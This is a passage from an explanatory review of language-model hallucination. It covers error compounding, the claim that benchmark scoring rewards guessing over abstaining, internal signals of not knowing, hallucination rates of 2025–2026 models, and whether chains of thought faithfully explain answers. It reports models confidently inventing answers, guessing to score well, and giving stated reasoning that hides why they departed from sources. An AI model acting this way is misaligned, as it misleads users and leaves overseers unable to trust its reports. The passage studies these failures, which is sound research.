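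The same formula also shows how much small improvements help. Sinha and colleagues calculate the number of steps $H$ at which the chance of success falls to $s$:

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a 50% chance of success, $H$ is about 69 steps at 99% per-step accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but self-conditioning makes a model more likely to err after earlier errors, so long tasks are harder than the formula predicts. It also assumes that the model never corrects its errors, so self-correction makes long tasks easier than predicted.

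A model can build on its mistakes because it reads its own output, but the architecture does not determine how often this happens. Minimum Risk Training reduced hallucinated translations without changing the network's design. The Qwen3 models in the adding task are an even clearer case, because users can switch their reasoning on or off, and the same networks were sensitive to planted errors only when it was off. None of these experiments included a model that generates text in some other way, so they can't show whether a different architecture would do better.

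### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to remove the earlier replies. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the context, Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for longer. This works for a running total, where only the latest value matters, but in other conversations it could remove important information, such as an allergy the user mentioned ten messages ago. Asking Gemma3 models to check their previous answers helped at first but filled up their context sooner, and Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

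How well a model learns to correct errors depends on the source of the errors it practises on. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial mistakes into reasoning and trained models to recognise and fix them. Performance hardly improved, and even when a model detected its own error, it often repeated it. They attribute this largely to differences between the artificial mistakes and the models' own. The problem resembles exposure bias, in which models also train on text they did not produce.

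Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on text it generates itself, has worked better. Nam and colleagues report that adding artificial errors to the training conversations improved performance after bad contexts by 43–60% over the same method without the errors. The errors were artificial here too, but the model had to learn for itself how to recover from them.

Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward both correct final answers and responses to which the original model would have assigned a high probability if it had received all the information at once. On maths problems given in parts, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 63.8% to 85.7%. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 80.3%, so the extra reward accounts for only about a quarter of the gain. When the user corrected earlier details instead, ordinary reinforcement learning did slightly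 better (83.6% against 82.2%).

Another approach is to find the mistake and keep the rest of the conversation. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes Loci, a system for assistants that misunderstand a request. If a user wants a flight that leaves at 6 p.m. or later, but the assistant records that it must leave before 6 p.m., every flight it suggests will be wrong. When the user rejects one, Loci estimates the probability that each recorded requirement excluded what the user wanted. It then uses that probability to decide whether to keep each requirement, ask the user about it or delete it.

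In conversations where misunderstandings arose naturally, Loci needed 46–79% fewer additional turns to recover than the best alternative tested. But it starts only after the user rejects a suggestion, and a user who asks about an unfamiliar court case may have no reason to reject a made-up answer.

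## The view that models guess because scoring rewards it

A model could avoid many errors, and later errors that build on them, by answering "I don't know". Today's assistants can do this but often don't. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked for more context.

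The theorems about rare facts explain why a pretrained model would guess. In the second half of the 2026 *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing survives the later training meant to reduce it because developers compare models using tests that reward guessing. Their argument concerns false answers, rather than claims that a supplied document doesn't support.

### Why a guess beats an abstention

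Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, such as "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing never does worse on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that it always does better if the list of plausible answers is finite and contains a right one, because at least one answer on the list must then have some chance of being right.

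Guessing a birthday at random gains only 1/365 of a point on average, but over thousands of questions such small gains can change a model's ranking.

Scoring can favor guessing even when a model has no information about how a test is scored, because developers keep the versions that score well. Suppose two versions of a model can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets four of them right. A developer who looks only at accuracy will choose the version that guesses, with 64 right answers instead of 60, even though it also gives 36 wrong answers and the other gives none.

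### Putting a price on errors

A long-standing remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school exams do. Let $L$ be the penalty for an error, with one point for a right answer and zero for an abstention. Answering is worthwhile when its expected score is above zero:

$$p - L(1-p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L} = t$$

With a penalty of 3, the threshold $t$ is 3/4. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 60%, it would lose 0.6 points on average, so it should abstain. In the example with 100 questions, the guesser's score would fall to 64 − 3 × 36 = −44, while the cautious version would keep its 60 points.

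A test can create the same incentive as a penalty for errors by giving one point for a right answer, $t$ points for an abstention and none for an error. Penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points correspond to $t$ values of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state these rules, which they call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, a model with 60% confidence in an answer has no basis for choosing whether to give it. The right choice varies with the situation, since a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. When the question states the penalty, the same model can guess on one test and decline to answer on another.

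### What popular tests reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four public leaderboards that rank models, to find out how common right-or-wrong scoring is. Nine of the ten gave no credit for abstaining. These nine included multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics, Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields) and SWE-bench, in which models try to fix software. On SWE-bench, a model gets the same score for a faulty fix as for admitting that it couldn't find a fix.

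The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' messages on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some issues, such as hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. A reply of "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

Ten tests is a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose the leaderboards themselves. They found exceptions on less prominent leaderboards. For instance, one social bias test has a question about a Christian and a Muslim who both fled the scene of a planted bomb. The model must say which of them probably planted it, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. But the nine tests are well known, and Google, OpenAI and Stanford's annual AI report have published results for several of them.

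Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration, which is how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

### A case study with four models

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether stating the rules would make developers more willing to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They used the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, the factual quiz, and four leading models of the time. In this method, a model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one. Otherwise it says "I don't know".

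Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without the check, then with it. The wrong-answer rates are calculated from the published scores, since a score with a penalty of 1 is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

| Model | Right answers, no rubric | Wrong answers, no rubric | Score when told to guess | Score when told the penalty is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
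| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Without a rubric, the check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer seeking a high rank on an accuracy leaderboard would reject it. With a stated rubric, the check improved every score.

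The improvement in the "told to guess" column is less impressive than it looks because the procedure was different. Since the instructions said to guess, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. A developer could do the same on an ordinary accuracy test. The comparison still shows that a stated rubric lets a developer use one method for cautious answers and another for guesses without losing points on either.

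Stating the rules also helped without the check. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question mentioned the penalty.

The models were still overconfident. They generally abstained more as the stakes rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three-quarters of a model's answers were right, although the rubric made abstaining the better choice when an answer's chance of being right was below that level. Scoring rules can't fully explain this overconfidence, because here the rules favoured caution and the models were given them.

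### How much scores shape the models

The case study shows which method a leaderboard would favour, but it doesn't show that leaderboards have made any model guess more. Kalai and colleagues state that developers in effect optimise scores throughout development, including when they choose data and algorithms, but the paper gives no data on such choices. In a 2025 summary for OpenAI, they also accept that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

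Kalai and colleagues declare in their *Nature* paper that three of the four authors are or were OpenAI employees. Those three were in a good position to know how a leading developer chooses its models. But OpenAI also benefits from an explanation that puts much of the blame on public tests rather than on developers, who choose which scores to pursue. This doesn't affect the mathematics, which anyone can check, but it is a reason to want independent evidence about how developers make these choices.

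Companies can resist the pressure that accuracy tests may create, and some have accepted lower accuracy in return for fewer errors. When Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the older o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the other 63.2%. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

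Training experiments provide more direct evidence that rewards affect guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewarded models for saying "I don't know". Changing the size of this reward shifted the balance between accuracy and hallucination across several models and datasets. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

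These results support the idea that models guess when their training rewards guessing. Leaderboards influence training only indirectly, through developers' decisions.

### Whether models have a sign that they do not know

Rewarding abstention helps only if a model can predict, at least roughly, which of its answers are wrong. Otherwise a larger penalty for wrong answers would make it decline questions at random.

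GPT-5-mini's SimpleQA results suggest that the model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. It attempted 36.8% of the questions and got 43% of those right. When instructed to guess, it attempted 98.5%, but the share of all questions it got right rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%. If it did about equally well on the questions it had attempted before, only about 9% of the additional answers were right.

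In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) found a similar signal in much weaker dialogue models, built for casual conversation. The models were poorly linguistically calibrated, meaning that their expressions of doubt or confidence did not match how likely an answer was to be wrong or right. Yet the researchers could accurately predict the likelihood that an answer was correct. When they included this information in training a model whose style they could control, its wording matched its accuracy much better.

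That result separates two problems that look the same to a user. A model may have no information about whether its answer is right, or it may have some and still phrase the answer confidently. Better training can address the second problem without teaching the model any new facts.

Later studies looked for the signal inside the network. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into many simpler patterns. They found some patterns that indicated whether the model recognised an entity such as an athlete or a film. Strengthening these patterns could make the model refuse questions about familiar entities, or invent details about unfamiliar ones that it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

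Ferrando and colleagues found the patterns in a model that had only been pretrained, but the same patterns also affected refusals in the version fine-tuned for chat. This suggests that fine-tuning linked an existing signal of unfamiliarity to refusing to answer.

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that led the model to decline to answer were active by default, and features for familiar names suppressed them. The model normally declined to say which sport Michael Batkin, an unknown person, plays. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, it replied that Batkin plays chess. The question and the model's stored facts were unchanged, so this is good evidence that misclassifying a name as familiar can cause a model to fabricate an answer.

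### When the sign is too weak

If models have this information, they should abstain more reliably than they do. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, investigated why they don't, using ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They tested the models on questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that didn't contain the answer, and questions that required several facts, one of which was missing. Each set also included answerable questions.

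Just before a model wrote its first token, Nguyen and colleagues compared its highest score for any token that could begin an answer with its highest score for any token that could begin an admission such as "I don't know". The difference, called the commit-abstain margin, correctly predicted in 97.6% of cases whether the model would answer.

The margin also tended to be higher for questions that had an answer. In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time. The models still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

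Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision whether to answer or abstain to a small share of each network's components, typically about 5%. Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Strengthening the answering components tenfold almost stopped the models from abstaining on answerable questions, but strengthening the abstaining components a thousandfold barely reduced the number of unanswerable questions the models answered.

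A small classifier trained on the activity of these components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models' own margins at deciding whether to answer. So the networks contained useful information that their replies didn't reflect. The classifier may have learned how the test-makers phrase unanswerable questions, although it also worked on benchmarks that weren't in its training data.

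Another reason to be careful with this result is that detecting that a passage doesn't contain an answer, or that nobody knows one, is different from detecting that the model hasn't learned the answer. The experiments on familiar names are more relevant to questions about obscure people, while this one is more relevant to assistants that work from documents.

### Obscure items and invented ones

Fan and colleagues added a smaller experiment to HalluHard to see when models abstain. It has 350 short questions in seven groups of 50. Three groups cover extremely obscure or invented details in geography, history and science. The other four cover little-known real artworks, invented artworks, real research papers with fewer than 50 citations, and invented papers.

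One question, for example, asks for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar. Another asks which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, an invented work attributed to an artist called Aisha K. Belmonte. Fan and colleagues used the same question templates for real and invented items, so the wording didn't reveal which items were real.

Models abstained more often when asked about invented items and hallucinated more often about obscure real ones. The gap was large in both art and research. With 50 questions per group, each rate has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, so the experiment is better evidence of the gap's direction than of its exact size.

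Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title matches nothing in the training data, while an obscure real one may have left traces. The model then has some chance of answering correctly about the real title, and right-or-wrong scoring makes a guess worthwhile. But the mechanism found in Claude predicts the same pattern without involving scoring. A faintly recognised name could suppress the model's tendency to decline even if the model can't recall the answer. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train versions of one model with different rewards and ask each the same questions.

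Partial knowledge seems riskier than complete ignorance. In their 2025 summary, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can answer "I don't know", while a model that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. Tests that use only invented items may therefore make models look more cautious than they are with real but obscure subjects.

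Models abstained substantially more on these short questions than in HalluHard's long answers. If a model lacks the one fact a short question is about, it has little else to write, but a long answer can continue with something else.

### What reasoning training does to abstention

Reasoning models offer another test of the scoring account, because developers often train them with rewards for correct final answers. If such rewards encourage guessing, this training should make models less likely to decline to answer.

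*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which included questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Reasoning training made models worse at declining to answer, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training covers most directly. Using larger models helped little.

Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning switched on, especially on obscure real items, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less. They suggest that effective reasoning makes a model better at identifying questions beyond its knowledge.

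The two studies may disagree partly because they tested different abilities. One tested whether models can detect that a question is incomplete, and the other tested whether they can detect that they lack the answer, as with a question about an obscure painting. The companies may also have used different rewards. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 to abstain when uncertain, its results would also fit the view that models guess because scoring rewards it. The companies don't publish these details, so the comparison can't show whether that view is correct.

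*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but fail to abstain when a problem is unsolvable. More reasoning may not help if training hasn't taught the model to use this distinction when deciding whether to answer.

### Guesses that scoring does not explain

Models guessed long before anyone rewarded them for correct answers. The dialogue models in the 2022 audit learned only to imitate text but still made up jobs and hobbies. Kalai and colleagues' own theorems explain how next-word prediction produces guesses, so scoring can at most explain why later training doesn't remove them.

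Fine-tuning data can also encourage guessing when answers aren't scored. Becker and colleagues' small model declined far fewer requests for biographies when the replies it was trained on included unfamiliar claims, although nothing in that training rewarded accuracy.

Models also make errors when they know the relevant facts, not only when they guess out of ignorance. Hu and colleagues found many such errors in their tests. In one of their examples, a prompt describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi as the possible answers. A model may still choose Einstein because he is so strongly associated with relativity. A penalty for errors would do little to prevent this error if the model gives its wrong answer a high probability.

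The consistency check has the same weakness, because a model that makes the same mistake twice will pass it. This may be why the check removed only about a third of Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers.

### The cost of abstaining too often

The check in the SimpleQA case study withheld right answers along with wrong ones. Grok 4 lost 13 percentage points of accuracy, more than a quarter of its right answers. Someone checking a drug dose might gladly accept that loss, but it may be too large for someone settling a bet.

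Changing the penalty only changes how sure a model must be before it answers. With a higher threshold, the model gives fewer false answers but also withholds more true ones. To improve on both counts, it must get better at telling true answers from false ones. Nguyen and colleagues' classifier did this to some extent, since it reduced mistaken abstentions by a factor of 2.5 while making better decisions overall.

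Open rubrics are also limited in practice, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because people rarely tell an assistant how sure it should be before answering. Tests without a stated rubric are therefore closer to normal use, where a model that behaves well under a stated 75% threshold may still misjudge what the user wants.

Scoring with only three outcomes (right, wrong or no answer) also has no category for hedged replies such as "I would guess 1874, but I'm not certain". Such a reply can be more useful than a confident guess or a refusal if the uncertainty it expresses matches the model's chance of being wrong.

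## Whether more capable models make fewer things up

The dialogue models in the 2022 audit were far weaker than today's assistants, so hallucination might disappear as models improve. Whether it would depends on which of the rival accounts of its cause is right.

If models make things up because they imitate their training replies, a more capable model should imitate those replies more closely. It might add fewer errors of its own, but unsupported claims would stay as common as they are in the data until developers changed it. If the cause is rare facts, a larger model should recall more of its training text and answer more questions correctly. But no model can recall a birthday that its training text never mentioned, and a calibrated one would still guess. If models go wrong by building on their own earlier words, more capable ones should improve somewhat, because they make fewer mistakes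 to build on.

If models guess because scoring rewards it, greater capability may not reduce guessing. A stronger model's guesses are right more often, so guessing earns it more points on a test that doesn't penalize errors. But if developers began to reward abstaining, guessing could drop sharply without any gain in knowledge.

### Size and generation

HalluHard, the test of long answers with citations, allows comparisons within families of models released in 2025. The table gives the percentage of claims (or, for programming, of whole answers) that Fan and colleagues counted as hallucinated when the models had no web search.

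| Model | Average | Law | Programming | Research | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 77.3 | 71.0 | 96.9 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.9 | 63.5 | 54.7 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 52.8 | 50.3 | 91.1 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 64.8 | 46.9 | 41.2 | 87.3 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8 | 46.4 | 36.8 | 79.4 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8 | 33.5 | 32.2 | 75.3 | 74.0 |
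| DeepSeek-Chat | 75.8 | 56.4 | 67.8 | 90.1 | 89.0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 76.8 | 55.7 | 74.6 | 88.6 | 88.1 |

The average fell from 85.1% for the smallest GPT-5 model to 71.8% for the largest. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models followed the same pattern, with 79.5% for Haiku, 65.6% for Sonnet and 60.0% for Opus, the most capable of the three. Size may not be the only difference, since the companies could have trained each version differently.

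The fall in the GPT-5 family was very uneven across the four fields, though Fan and colleagues describe it as consistent. From the smallest model to the largest, the rate dropped by more than 20 points in law and programming, by about six in research and by less than three in medicine. Between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, it didn't fall in medicine at all. One possible reason is that the details of a research paper or a medical guideline often appear only in the full document. A larger model's extra capacity doesn't help much with details that its training text barely covered.

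The next generation, GPT-5.2, did better on these subjects. When neither model used reasoning, its hallucination rate was 20 points lower than GPT-5's in medicine and 12 points lower in research. GPT-5.2 may have learned more facts, or it may have learned to make safer claims. HalluHard can't show which, because it checks the claims a model makes, not what the model knows.

The high rates in the table are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions. They note that the GPT-5 family's rate can be as low as about 1% on LongFact, an older test of long answers on well-documented topics.

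### Reasoning

Switching on reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's average hallucination rate from 58.8% to 53.8%. Law accounted for nearly two-thirds of that drop, and the rate in medicine rose slightly. GPT-5's average fell by more, and its rate fell in every field.

Reasoning did not reduce hallucination overall in DeepSeek's models. The reasoning version did very slightly better in three fields, but its hallucination rate in programming was almost seven points higher. Fan and colleagues conclude that reasoning has to be "effective" to reduce hallucination. This is close to circular unless someone can identify effective reasoning without looking at the hallucination rate.

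They also varied how much two models reasoned, using only the legal questions.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucinated claims | Claims extracted | Different references cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 1,267 | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 1,449 | 798 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 1,472 | 882 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 1,477 | 920 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 1,184 | 734 |
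| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 1,389 | 895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,454 | 1,073 |

A little reasoning changed GPT-5.2's hallucination rate a lot, but adding more had an irregular effect. Extra effort barely changed the rate for Claude Opus 4.5. The claims for each setting come from 100 conversations, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

Fan and colleagues suggest that models write longer and more detailed answers when they reason more, which gives them more opportunities for error. The figures for Opus fit this explanation. It cited 46% more references at high effort than at low effort. The hallucination rate hardly changed while the number of claims grew, so the sample contained more correct claims but also more hallucinated ones, which rose from roughly 550 to 650.

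Fan and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Ravichander and others, in which larger models generally hallucinated less on tasks that called for an answer, but not necessarily on tasks where they should have refused. To study that difference, a test has to measure a model's knowledge separately from how it responds when it doesn't know the answer.

### Measuring knowledge and guessing separately

Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test that does this in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The original test had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. Models answer from memory, so a hallucination here is a false answer, not a claim that a supplied document fails to support.

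Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate covers only the remaining questions, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives this formula:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

So the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. The share of a model's answers that are false can be much lower, and the two are easy to confuse.

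GPT-5.5 is a good example. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reported an accuracy of 57%, the highest of any model at the time, and a hallucination rate of 86%. Out of every 100 questions, the model got 57 right and 43 not right. It gave wrong answers to 86% of those 43, or about 37 questions. That leaves about six that it declined or answered only in part. Wrong answers therefore made up 37% of all questions, not 86%. In general, with accuracy $a$ and hallucination rate $h$,

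$$\text{wrong answers as a share of all questions} = (1 - a) \times h$$

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, at 1%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on that page, at 67%.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

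### The leading models of 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 of the test, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected any that were ambiguous or wrong.

The change made a large difference to some models' hallucination rates. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went from 15% on the old questions to 4% on the new ones. This may be because a cautious model gives few wrong answers, so a small number of faulty questions can account for many of them. Rates from the two versions don't belong in the same ranking.

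The old-version results for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and the new-version results come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The values in the last column are calculated from the rounded figures using the formula above.

| Test version | Model | Results from | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
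|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March–April 2026 | 55% | 50% | 22% |
| 1 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 63% | 51% | 19% |
| 1 | Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 50% | 15% | 8% |
| 1.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | about 65% | 50% | 17% |
| 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| 1.1 | Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 48% | 4% | 2% |

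(The accuracy for Claude Opus 5.5 is worked out from its net score of 48 and its hallucination rate.)

As a group, models have improved quickly on this test. When the test launched in November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, and all but three were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Eleven months later, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54. The new questions can't explain the improvement, because models scored two points lower on them on average.

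But knowledge and guessing did not improve together, and this was clearest in Google's models. Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had almost the same accuracy, 56% and 55%, but Artificial Analysis gave them net scores of 16 and 33, so wrong answers fell from 40% of all questions to 22%. Gemini 4 Argon was much more capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro across a range of other tests and gave far fewer wrong answers, but its accuracy on these factual questions was five points lower.

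Accuracy then rose ten points from Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, but the hallucination rate went from 4% to 11%, and wrong answers from about 2% of all questions to 5%.

The rate hasn't fallen steadily across OpenAI's models either. GPT-6 Astra answered more questions correctly than GPT-5.5 and guessed much less often. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra on the same version of the test. GPT-6.2 Astra nevertheless scored five points higher on Artificial Analysis' index of overall capability. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%.

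A model can have a higher hallucination rate and still give fewer wrong answers, because the rate covers only the questions it doesn't answer correctly. If a model's accuracy rises from 60% to 70% while its hallucination rate rises from 50% to 59%, wrong answers fall from 20% of all questions to about 18%. This could have happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2.

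Differences between companies are harder to explain by capability. GPT-6.2 Astra was only about two points ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on the overall index, but its hallucination rate was more than five times as high. With 3,000 questions, sampling error can't account for a gap that large.

Part of the gap could arise because each model's rate covers only the questions that model failed to answer correctly. A model that knows more is left with more obscure questions, and Fan and colleagues found that models are especially likely to guess about obscure things that really exist. A fairer comparison would use only questions that neither model could answer. Even so, Carbon and GPT-5.5 had similar accuracy on their respective versions, and Carbon abstained far more often.

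### What follows from treating them as separate

Developers can reduce false answers by giving a model more knowledge or by making it more willing to abstain. GPT-5.5's results give a rough idea of how much each could help. If its accuracy rose from 57% to 68%, the highest on version 1.1 at the start of November 2026, and its hallucination rate stayed the same, wrong answers would fall from 37% of all questions to 28%. If its accuracy stayed at 57% and its hallucination rate fell to Carbon's 11%, wrong answers would fall to 5%. These estimates are only illustrative because the figures come from different versions of the test.

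It also favours abstaining a little too much. A model that guesses less loses some right answers, as GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA when it was allowed to decline. Accuracy therefore depends on how often a model answers as well as on how many questions it could answer correctly, and some of Argon's low accuracy may come from declining questions it would have got right.

These results fit the scoring account's prediction that guessing can change without a change in knowledge. They don't show that rewards caused the change, because a company could also have altered its fine-tuning data or made the model better at recognising gaps in its knowledge. They also fit the theory about rare facts, since even the most knowledgeable model on version 1.1 answered only about two thirds of the questions correctly. They conflict only with the idea that hallucination will disappear as a by-product of general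 progress.

Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. On the old version, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon had nearly equal net scores, 43 and 42, although Astra's share of right answers was 13 points higher and it gave more than twice as many wrong ones. Astra leads 63 to 50 if errors carry no penalty, but Argon leads about 28 to 6 if each error loses three points.

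## What these failures imply for trusting a model's explanations

People who doubt an assistant's answer often ask it for a source or a reason. Most assistants will supply one, but they generate it the same way they generated the answer, so a model that invents facts might also invent its reasons for stating them.

### Faithful to a source, to the world or to the process

Suppose the lighthouse in the earlier example were real and well known. An assistant given the snippet writes that the lighthouse opened in 1874 and explains that it took the date from the snippet. The date is true and the snippet supports it, but the model may have recalled it from its training data and might have given the same answer without the snippet. In that case, its explanation is wrong even though everything it wrote about the lighthouse is right.

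An explanation is faithful if the reasons a model states match the process that produced its answer. Checking this requires knowing what the model would have written if the snippet had been missing or had given another date, and neither the snippet nor an encyclopaedia contains that information.

A model can also depart from its source openly. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* includes a test in which models had to stay faithful to sources that the study classes as opposing. It reports that in 65.1% of cases, Claude argued in its written reasoning that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source while discussing only the document's structure in its reasoning, so a reader can't learn from that reasoning why the model departed.

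The reasoning a model writes before its final answer is called a "chain of thought". *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for calling it a faithful explanation. The stated steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on them rather than on some hidden factor, and they must include every important cause, though not every internal computation. Barez and colleagues add that the reasoning should be sound, but accept that a model can reason badly and still report that reasoning accurately.

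Many researchers already rely on chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, the central claims depended on the written reasoning reflecting what the model had computed.

### The argument for distrust

The argument has three premises:

1. A model writes its explanations by the same procedure as its answers.
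2. Training rewards explanations that look right, whether or not they describe what happened.
3. The model has only limited access to its own computation.

If all three are true, a stated reason is weak evidence of how an answer came about unless someone has tested it.

The dialogue studies support the claim that a model generates an explanation the same way it generates the rest of a reply, as a series of tokens. When GPT-2 claimed 15 years of experience in cinematography, it was in effect giving a false explanation of how it knew about the subject. GPT-4 came closer still to inventing reasons when it cited false factors and flights to support its wrong first answers.

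The evidence from dialogue only partly supports the premise about training. Likelihood training has no term for whether an explanation matches the model's computation, just as it has none for truth. But today's assistants are then trained further with other rewards. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) argues that this training rewards reasons that human evaluators find acceptable, so models become good at producing them. This is plausible, but it needs evidence from models trained this way.

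The 2022 audit did not examine how the models arrived at their replies, so it provides no evidence about whether a model has access to its own computation.

Even together, the premises don't imply that most of a model's explanations are false. A model that copies human explanations could still be right if it used the method it describes, just as a person who describes the addition method they learned at school is right if they used it. Only experiments can show how often such a model's explanations are right.

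### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, produces an answer. They built an approximate copy of the network out of features, which are patterns of activity that people can often label, and mapped how the features influence one another. They then tested the map by changing features in the original model.

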